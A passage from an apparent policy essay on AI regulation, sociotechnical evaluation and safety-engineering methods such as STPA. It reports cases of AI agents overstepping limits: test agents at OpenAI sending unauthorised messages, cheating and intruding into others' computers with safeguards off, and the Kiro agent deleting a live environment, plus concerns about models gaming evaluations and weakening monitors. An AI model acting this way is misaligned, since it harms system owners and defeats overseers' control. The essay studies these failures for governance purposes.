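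The law is weaker on what happens next. If OpenAI had sent the state its regular summary of risk from internal use at the end of June, the staff preparing it would have needed to know about the unauthorised activity in May and the alert on the 27th, and to see that both bore on catastrophic risk. OpenAI says that even the people leading its response in July did not see the importance of that activity. The summary would probably have left out the most useful fact, even if no one had concealed anything.

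The term "internal use" is also unclear. Employees who have a model write code are plainly using it, but an ExploitGym run is a test, and the agents sent their first unauthorised messages during training. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, which suggests that the framework should cover use, testing and training. The duty to send summaries mentions only internal use, however, and a developer could reasonably read that as either including or excluding testing and training.

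Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie report is sympathetic to the law, write that California still has work to do, including making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised intrusion by their agents into someone else's computers would have covered the July breach, whether or not it involved deception.

### Tracing an incident through many hands

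When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and it may be impossible to find one whose contribution was both decisive and blameworthy. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI agents make the problem worse by adding contributors that cannot bear responsibility.

The July breach had causes at every level. OpenAI's training rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused trouble. The test's designers had included some impossible tasks, though Wijk and colleagues say this was unintentional and hard to avoid. The internal service that the agents misused came from another company and contained flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI's staff connected the service to the agents, switched off safeguards and let the run continue after an alert. Then 700 agents each did a part, though not equally. One of them sent about a tenth of the board's task assignments during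 the periods when it was active.

To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs access to all of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such an inquiry to establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's incident rules require a developer to admit such independent investigators, and OpenAI admitted METR and Redwood Research by choice.

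Hammond and colleagues identify two difficulties in assigning legal responsibility. First, it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for a single agent's act, because liability often depends on failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Second, when several agents with different owners contribute to a harm, it may be unclear how to divide the blame. They think existing doctrine can help with the second difficulty. Under joint and several liability, for instance, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of those responsible. The first difficulty has shrunk since July, because a developer that runs large numbers of capable agents with reduced safeguards can no longer easily claim that it had no reason to expect them to cooperate or escape.

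Blame was also easier to divide at OpenAI than it will often be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how far the agents are governed in common. One organisation may govern all of them, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them. OpenAI's agents belonged to the first group, where a single company can stop everything. Many people were involved, but most of them worked for OpenAI. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic had trained the model, the UK institute was running it, and the target belonged to neither. A loss caused jointly by the start-up's office agent and a supplier's agent would involve four organisations.

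### Systems, or the developer's own conduct

The July breach lends support to critics who say that frontier law neglects systems. OpenAI's technical report says that certain safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but those safeguards are part of its products, not the model, and the test ran without them. A score for one isolated agent would not have predicted what 1,200 connected agents did. Interaction contributed to the failure, even if Anderson is right that the agents involved were already inclined to cheat.

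But a law aimed at AI systems in use would have missed the breach, just as a law aimed at released models would have, because there was no customer, no deployer in the European sense, no product and no intended purpose. The harm came from a capability evaluation, which model-level governance depends on. Eliciting a model's capabilities more fully, with fewer safeguards, more tools and longer runs, makes a test more informative but also more dangerous unless containment improves too. The laws cover how to judge the results of such tests in much more detail than how to run them safely.

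The breach is therefore better evidence that the law neglects developers' conduct than that it neglects systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for supervising companies fits the breach closely, since a bank examiner would check whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. California has adopted part of that approach, and its framework duty could support a case against a developer that ignored its own containment rules. The EU's duties on model providers include cybersecurity protection, but they may not apply to a model that never reaches the market.

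The same diagnosis does not apply to the other two cases. GTG-1002 used a released product, and Anthropic could have caught it sooner by tracking a task across many copies of the model. In the Mythos 5 case, some of the conduct was that of a public testing body. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's model rules would supervise that body, even if they covered every developer's laboratory.

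## What mandated tests leave out about people and settings of use

Tools, fine-tuning and contact with other agents all change what a model does. Harm also depends on who reads the output, what they already know and what they do next, but most tests of models leave these people out. Sociotechnical evaluation tries to fill this gap by assessing a technology together with the people, organisations and settings that shape its effects.

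### Three layers of evaluation

A team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to organise this work. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, start from the idea that context determines whether an ability causes harm. They describe three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of that context:

- *Capability* covers the model and its technical parts, such as training data and filters, examined alone. It includes dangerous abilities, but also factual errors, stereotypes and energy use.
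- *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use the system. Evaluators ask whether it works and for whom, whether people trust it too much, and how easily a malicious user can get what they want from it.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. Some of these effects appear only when very many people use a system, and some are too small to notice in any one user.

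The main example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model makes false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels its output as machine-made, so evaluators have to study people using the application. Whether false statements damage public knowledge also depends partly on institutions outside the product, such as fact-checkers.

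Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the layers overlap. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, measures a model's capabilities, but a record of how hard the testers had to work is also evidence about human interaction.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most examined capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. The survey is now three years old and left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. It covers the evaluations researchers had built, but the law influences which evaluations developers run.

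### The framing trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors, describes several mistakes that computer scientists make when they try to build fair software. One, the framing trap, is to leave out part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

Their example is the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Its designers might check that the scores are equally accurate for two racial groups, but the software only advises, and a judge decides whom to release. If judges tend to follow high scores for one group and disregard them for the other, the court can treat the groups unequally even though the scores passed the designers' test, which left out the judges' decisions.

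Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian have since extended their argument to general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why older software was easier to evaluate. A credit-scoring program has one job, so an evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single job, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, whose connection to performance on real tasks is "often quite tenuous". Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at such models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

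### Where the required tests fall

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names many more methods than the American statutes do. The table sorts the main ones, and their nearest equivalents in California, New York and Illinois law, into the three layers.

| Source | Method or duty | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model evaluations | Question sets, benchmarks, set tasks, stand-in tests for classified knowledge, and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it) | Capability |
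| EU Code, model evaluations | Red-teaming and simulations | Capability, and human interaction if testers record the effort involved or simulate users |
| EU Code, model evaluations | Human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something | Human interaction |
| EU Code, background information | Interviews, surveys and consultations with the public | Human interaction, sometimes systemic impact |
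| EU Code, background information | Past incidents, market analysis and forecasts | Mostly systemic impact |
| EU Code, after release | User feedback, reporting channels, monitoring of public forums, talks with affected groups | Human interaction and systemic impact |
| State laws, safety framework | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the developer assesses by its own method | Capability |
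| State laws, after an incident | Reports of critical safety incidents | Mostly human interaction or systemic impact, once harm has occurred |

The Code covers all three layers, so European law does take people into account. But among the Code's evaluations, only human uplift studies clearly require users. The Code lists these studies as an example, so a developer can comply without running one. Evaluations under the Code are meant to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" makes effects optional.

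Capability also counts for more than other evidence in the decision that follows, because a provider can base its risk tiers on capability alone, although it must still consider the other evidence. One reason is that measurable tiers set in advance stop a company from relaxing its tolerance for risk just before a release, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A company could reinterpret a set of interviews more easily than a test score.

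This choice creates a mismatch, however, because the Code describes some of its four fixed risks in terms of people. The risk from biological and similar weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and how high a barrier is depends on the person facing it as well as on the model. Harmful manipulation means distorting what people believe or do. In both cases, evaluators have to draw conclusions about people from a measurement of the model. The Code calls for evidence that results carry over outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from the real world, but this documentation does not measure the effect of those differences.

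The Code treats harm to individuals differently before and after release. If a provider's model contributes to serious harm to one person's mental or physical health, the provider should report it to the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies. Before release, the full assessment looks for systemic risks, and bad advice to one person would rarely qualify.

### Novices in a laboratory

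Capability tests are supposed to inform, among other questions, whether AI helps amateurs make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question with human participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 adults from around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

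The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a stand-in virus not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

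The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group, though less conclusively. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. It also reached that goal about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose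 this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

These effects are much weaker than benchmarks would suggest, since leading models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

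A model test can therefore overstate risk. Anyone who took the benchmark scores as a measure of what a novice could do would have expected too much. The experts and skilled forecasters whom the researchers surveyed also expected too much, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core tasks.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless, however. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a 90 percent chance would have required roughly 450 to 500 people in each group, about six times as many as took part. The participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside their sessions, so determined people might do better. Newer models and specialised biology tools have since appeared. On the other hand, participants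 did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, examined a much more ordinary risk, following a chatbot's advice about health or money. They based their questions on Reddit posts, worded them so that anyone could ask them, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

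To represent the users, the researchers asked people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer twice for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then after reading a client's profile.

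| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 for health, 4 to 5 for finance | 4 for health, about the same for finance |
| High | 5 (safe) | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The scores without a profile were therefore too favorable for the most vulnerable clients and, if anything, slightly too harsh for the least vulnerable. An evaluation that assumes an average user can make both errors at once, and neither will show in its average score.

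Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if users told the chatbot more about themselves, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They tried the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, which were largely the same. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it remained about a point below the score that a judge without the profile gave the same answers.

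The evidence is weaker than the clear pattern suggests. Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts, and a judge that has just read about a person's debts and illness might mark down almost any advice. The clients were invented, each conversation was a single question, and nobody acted on the advice, so the study measured opinions about danger, not actual harm. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, it adds information about people to a capability test without observing any people. Still, it shows with a simple method that a safety score depends on which user the evaluator has in mind.

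Taken with the laboratory trial, it also suggests when a test of the model is most informative. A model cannot help someone make a virus if it lacks the knowledge, so a low score is good evidence of low risk, provided the testers tried thoroughly to draw out the model's abilities. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the user may still fail in the laboratory. Financial advice can do harm even if the model has no dangerous ability, because a sensible answer can ruin someone who cannot afford to follow it. A good score on financial advice is therefore weak evidence of safety.

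### What it would take to test with people

Trials like the one in Boston give the most direct evidence about cause, but they are expensive and slow. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. The sessions alone took 39 working days, almost twice the Code's suggested minimum for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and the results appeared almost six months later. A developer could not run such a trial for every release without delaying each one by months. It might instead run one large trial for each generation of models and use the results to interpret its quicker tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) similarly recommends, in its work on safety benchmarks, reserving the more rigorous and costly evaluations for only some models.

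Some trials would be unethical in any form. Researchers can ask novices to make a harmless virus, but they cannot give ill or indebted people advice they believe is dangerous to see what happens.

Field tests put a system into the place where people will use it, such as a hospital, and can reveal uses that its designers never intended. They need the institution's cooperation, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, began Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines model tests, red-teaming and field tests with ordinary users. Its pilot used low-stakes applications, such as a meal planner. Companies choose whether to take part, so ARIA will tend to reveal least about those with something to hide. Its tests also do not cover systemic impact, which no single test session could capture.

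Monitoring after release avoids the artificial setting of a trial by recording what people actually do. It can also pick up rare harms that a trial of 153 people would probably miss. But it begins only when people are already exposed, and it has no comparison group. If some users of a chatbot go bankrupt, the developer cannot easily tell whether they would have done so anyway. Under the Code, a provider must monitor its model in products that it supplies or deploys itself. For customers' products, the provider relies largely on feedback, incident reports and public information.

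The Code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. That access helps evaluators test what the models can do. To study how people interact with the models, they would need records of real conversations, which companies hold and which contain private information.

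Kempermann and colleagues see a possible route through the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires designated platforms and search engines to assess risks including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and it lets approved researchers study the services' data. ChatGPT had 41.3 million users in the EU by March 2025, and Kempermann and colleagues thought it increasingly likely to be designated. The duty would depend on the size of the service, not on compute.

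### Catastrophic misuse and the role of other laws

Defenders of the frontier laws can reply that these problems matter less for the harms those laws address. Bad financial advice harms particular people in particular circumstances, but a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen would need only one capable and malicious user to cause harm. If millions of people have access, the developer cannot rule that person out, so it makes sense to ask what the model could do for the most dangerous user rather than the average one. On this view the Boston trial measured the wrong thing, since the danger comes from the rare person who would have finished.

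This argument is a sound reason to test the model before release, but the harm also depends on conditions that a model test does not measure. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well a country could withstand AI-related attacks. For biological and chemical attacks, their indicators include the presence of extremist groups, the availability of materials and expertise, stocks of medicines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, they include how quickly organisations install security updates. When they tried the method on Australia, they found useful data on health emergencies but no comparable index for cybersecurity. They also had no agreed threshold for calling a country prepared.

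Such measures can help a government decide where to strengthen its defences. They are less useful for deciding whether a company should release a particular model, because the conditions would be much the same for a rival's model and the developer cannot change them. Capability is still the most relevant thing to measure for that decision.

How well tests without people can measure the risk of misuse depends on how much of the work a person must do. An agent that attacks a computer network carries out most of the steps itself, so a test in a realistic network can come close to a real attack. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, at least until machines take it over, and the Boston trial shows how much can go wrong there. The case for testing only the model is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for pathogens. Even for cyberattacks, developers have to imagine what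 attackers will try, and Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Defenders can also repeat the argument that frontier law complements the laws on ordinary uses. Wang and colleagues note that regulators apply existing rules on employment, credit and housing to software that makes decisions in those areas. A lender that discriminates is liable whether or not it used a general-purpose model. Privacy law governs the personal data that people type into a chatbot, and consumer law can reach a company that makes misleading claims about its product. Requiring developers to study how advice affects debtors and patients under every frontier law would duplicate some of this work and might distract a small regulator from the rare disasters it was set up to prevent.

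This is convincing where an institution stands between the model and the person. A bank that uses a model to assess loans has legal duties to the applicant, and the EU's rules for high-risk uses add to them. The clients in *Safe for Whom?* ask a general chatbot about their debts at home, where no lender, clinician or deployer has duties towards them. Consumer and liability law may help them after they lose money, but it does not generally require anyone to find out beforehand how the advice affects people in their position. The Code's 15-day incident report may then be the first formal record of the harm, if the harm is serious and the provider hears about it.

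## Safety engineering and the limits of certifying a component

Engineers who assess aircraft or medical devices start from the setting in which people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers began to respond to the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Frontier AI laws rely heavily on component-level assurance, which is evidence that one part of a system is safe when assessed separately from the system in which it will work. Safety engineers are familiar with this kind of evidence and wary of it.

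### Hazards, controls and safety cases

In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that people with a stake in a system want to avoid, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a situation that could lead to a loss. A syringe pump running at the wrong rate is a hazard, even if a nurse notices it before the patient is harmed. A control is anything that prevents the hazard or keeps it from becoming a loss, such as a second valve, an alarm or a rule that two nurses check the setting.

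The same machine can present different hazards in different places. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can use and take special care over its control software. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Certifying the robot as safe without specifying a setting would therefore be of little use to the care home or the factory.

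Engineers therefore often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. They break the main claim into smaller ones, for example that the designers have controlled each hazard, until they can support each claim with evidence such as a test result. In many industries the developer starts the safety case early and revises it throughout the product's life. Independent assessors check it before a regulator approves the product, and the greater the possible harm, the more independent they generally have to be.

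A frontier safety framework starts instead from what the model can do. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety and the older practice "downstream" safety. They find that upstream assessors treat risk as an aspect of capability and generally leave out the context. For example, the ability to act autonomously could help a model search for biological signs of cancer or cause harm, and an assessor can't tell which without knowing the application.

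The two traditions also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A downstream engineer may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation, while attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may succeed in tens of percent of tests. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unacceptable, because that depends on their use, which the frameworks largely omit.

### Broken parts and inadequate control

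Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that might break. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with a hazard and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An overdose from a syringe pump might require a valve to stick open and an alarm to fail at the same time. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the parts, lists the ways each can fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole machine. Designers use the results to remove single points of failure, for example by adding a second valve.

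Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that many accidents happen even when every part works as designed. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control, meaning that some person, program or organisation failed to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause this failure, but so can a late warning, a badly written rule or a mistaken belief about what the system was doing.

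On this view, reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples. A facial recognition program may identify people accurately and still be dangerous because someone is using it to persecute them. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because airlines update them with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that one can assess the reliability of a model by itself, but its safety only as part of a wider system that includes people and procedures.

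Older methods such as fault trees and FMEA are still useful, and McDermid and colleagues rely on both in their account of good practice. They suit machines with known parts that fail in known ways. They are harder to apply to an AI agent that carries out a valid command at the wrong moment, because it may be unclear which part failed.

### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

Leveson's model led to a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have used in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's four stages. An invented case can illustrate them, in which a company runs an online billing service and lets engineers use a coding agent that has rights over the live servers.

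The analyst begins with the losses the company and its customers want to avoid:

- L1: customers cannot use the service.
- L2: the company permanently loses customers' records.
- L3: outsiders obtain those records.

The analyst next identifies the hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. In this case the hazards might be that the live service has stopped (H1), that its data has no usable backup (H2) or that an intruder has access to it (H3). Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the live service must not stop". The analyst can add another constraint in case the first one fails, such as "if the service stops, staff must be able to restore it within an hour".

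The second stage is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. A platform team sets permissions and makes backups. An engineer gives the agent tasks, approves its commands and can stop it. The agent sends commands to the servers. In return, the servers send logs to the agent, the agent reports to the engineer, and automatic alerts go to the platform team. The agent is therefore a controller that the engineer also controls.

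At the third stage, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for two actions. An "environment" here means the servers, databases and settings on which a program runs.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Agent deletes an environment | Engineer approves a command |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing when needed | The agent leaves an environment running after an intruder has entered it (H3) | The engineer does not approve an urgent repair, and the service stays down (H1) |
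| The action itself causes a hazard | The agent deletes an environment that customers are using (H1) | She approves a deletion, thinking that it affects only a test copy (H1) |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old environment before the new one works (H1) | She approves a deletion before anyone has checked the backup (H2) |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The deletion stops halfway and leaves an environment that does not work (H1) | Her approval stays in force all day and covers later commands that she never sees (H1, H2) |

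The last stage is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to fix a fault in a billing report. She still has access to the live environment from an earlier job, and the agent works with her permissions. Rebuilding an environment is a normal way to clear such a fault in a test copy, and nothing in the logs shows that this environment is live, so the agent deletes it. The engineer expected the agent to ask first, as it had the day before, but she has forgotten that she approved all its commands for the session. The platform team receives an alert, sees her name on the deletion and takes it for planned maintenance.

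Every component in this scenario worked. The permissions system granted the access it was set to grant, the agent ran a valid command, and the alert arrived. The trouble came from the controllers' process models, the STPA term for their understanding of what they control. The agent, the engineer and the platform team each had an inaccurate process model, and none of them received the information that would have corrected it. Possible remedies include giving the agent its own restricted identity, labelling live environments, and requiring a second person to approve deletions.

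### The Kiro outage

This scenario was written with hindsight. It follows reports of the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Gardhouse and Oueslati attribute to the coding agent Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* report, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was disrupted for 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required.

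In a public reply, Amazon instead blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The newspaper reported a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

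Both accounts include an engineer whose access was too broad, so they overlap more than the argument over blame suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for authorisation on this occasion.

People ask "User error or AI error?" when they are looking for the part that failed. An analyst using STPA would ask why nothing stopped one person's mistake, or one agent's choice, from taking down a service. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, fits that approach. A company can believe that an employee made a mistake and also decide that its controls should have caught it, although The Decoder sees a tension between the remedy and blaming the user.

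A capability evaluation would probably have given Kiro a faulty environment in an isolated copy of the system and checked whether the agent could repair it. Deleting and rebuilding the environment might have counted as a success. A tester could also have checked whether Kiro tended to take destructive steps without permission, but it would have passed if it ran with its default settings and asked first, as Amazon says it does. To find the problem, the tester would have had to give Kiro the role that this engineer actually had, which was broader than Amazon itself had expected.

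Amazon's defence of its product therefore supports critics of model-level governance. If the cause was a misconfigured role, no test of the model alone could have found it. If the *Financial Times* account is right, the agent's judgement also played a part, and a test that gave the agent broad permissions and a choice of repairs might have shown that it preferred the drastic one. Such a test would still not have shown which Amazon engineers had too much access.

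### When safeguards fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and a serious accident, and each fails to stop 1 dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

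or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other failures remain independent, with probability 0.009 for each safeguard, and they coincide with probability 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This modest overlap in failures makes the accident about a thousand times more likely. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, but halving the share of common failures would halve the risk. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss about 100 dangerous commands in 10,000. A tester would have to run the same 10,000 commands through all three safeguards. About ten would get through if the safeguards had the shared cause of failure, and almost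 certainly none would without it. The one-tenth figure is an illustration, and a company would have to estimate its own.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components, such as a flood that knocks out both a pump and its backup. In a related problem, common-mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. McDermid and colleagues expect both to matter for AI. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If a company fine-tunes one copy of a model to do a job and another copy to check the work, a weakness in the original may affect both. McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about "deference", a proposed argument for safety cases in which a trusted AI adviser vouches that another AI is safe. They consider it the argument most prone to common-mode failure, particularly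 if the model learns to game its evaluation.

Organisations can also create a shared cause of failure without noticing. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical frontier laboratory's internal use of a coding agent, reconstructed from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods instead of fault trees and FMEA, which trace accidents to failures of individual parts, because loss of control may develop gradually and without a clear trigger. One of the related methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), helps an analyst trace how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident.

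The FRAM analysis found that the same internal policies at a laboratory shape the agent's permissions, the human review of its code and the monitoring of its activity. Over months, staff might grant exceptions, drop alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged while the agent writes more and more code. Each decision would be reasonable, but all of them would respond to the same pressures, and together they would weaken the controls. A new model could weaken them overnight, because the laboratory had set up its monitoring for the old one.

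Human review is also less independent than it looks. A reviewer often reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and may end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code afresh. Amazon is relying on human review after its retail website suffered several serious outages in March 2026. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's reply that only one incident involved AI tools directly and that AI-written code was not the root cause. According to The Decoder, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for code changes made with AI, which will help if the senior engineers have time to examine the changes. TechTarget cites a survey by a company that sells code-checking software, in which 96 percent of developers did not trust AI-written code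 to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it.

Pressure to adopt a tool could weaken several safeguards at once. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80 percent of employees to use the company's AI tool Kiro every week. Nobody has shown that this goal contributed to the outage, but an analyst would look for this kind of cause, and a test of Kiro would never reveal it.

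Carlucci and colleagues say that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and tests of a model's tendencies would not have produced any of their findings. Some of the findings are directly relevant to the published frameworks that California requires. Public documents describe an authority to pause or restrict a deployment but do not name who holds it. They name someone who can expand a deployment before an audit, but no one with the matching power to reduce it. A company may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so, but outsiders cannot tell, even if its framework is public and legally complete.

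### Assessing a car part without the car

The car industry offers a precedent for certifying a model on its own. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, introduced the "safety element out of context", a part that engineers can analyse independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues consider this similar in concept to evaluating AI models.

They add that, in their experience, this is difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. One manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, or one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle. Another might drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each wheel. The effect of a failure would presumably vary too, since a motor that cuts out on one wheel could pull the car to one side, while a motor on the axle would affect both wheels. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was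 more complex than analysing one actual design.

A language model is much harder to assess. The motor had a handful of possible layouts, all in cars, and its makers could list them. A model may draft emails in one company and run servers in another, and people may use it in ways that its developer never considered. Still, the precedent shows that safety engineers accept component assessment in some cases, and it can work if the possible uses are few enough to analyse.

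A supplier could make the task easier by stating the conditions under which its analysis holds, so that each buyer can check whether its own use meets them. European law requires a model provider to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, but the start-up that sells an ordinary office agent has no duty to check its product against that information. The American statutes impose neither as a general duty, although they require a developer's transparency report to state the model's intended uses and restrictions.

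McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers could supply a list of the general ways in which their models go wrong, which would be more useful than a score. One is distributional shift, which happens when conditions differ from those in the training data. A team building a self-driving car could then work out whether the differences between French and German roads, or between American and British roads, would lead the car to take an unsafe path. It could also check whether a sign used in two countries is the same size in both, so that the car can detect it from as far away. Nobody has yet developed a method for translating general failures into specific ones like these, and McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and in need of research.

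They also sketch a safety case in separate parts. One part would cover the general-purpose model, with evidence from evaluations and adversarial tests. Another would cover any model adapted for a particular purpose, and a third would cover the wider system, including monitoring and human oversight. Evidence about the model would be one input to the argument for the whole system. Frontier laws require something like the first part, while the EU's postponed duties on high-risk systems come closer to the third.

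### "Safe general-purpose AI"

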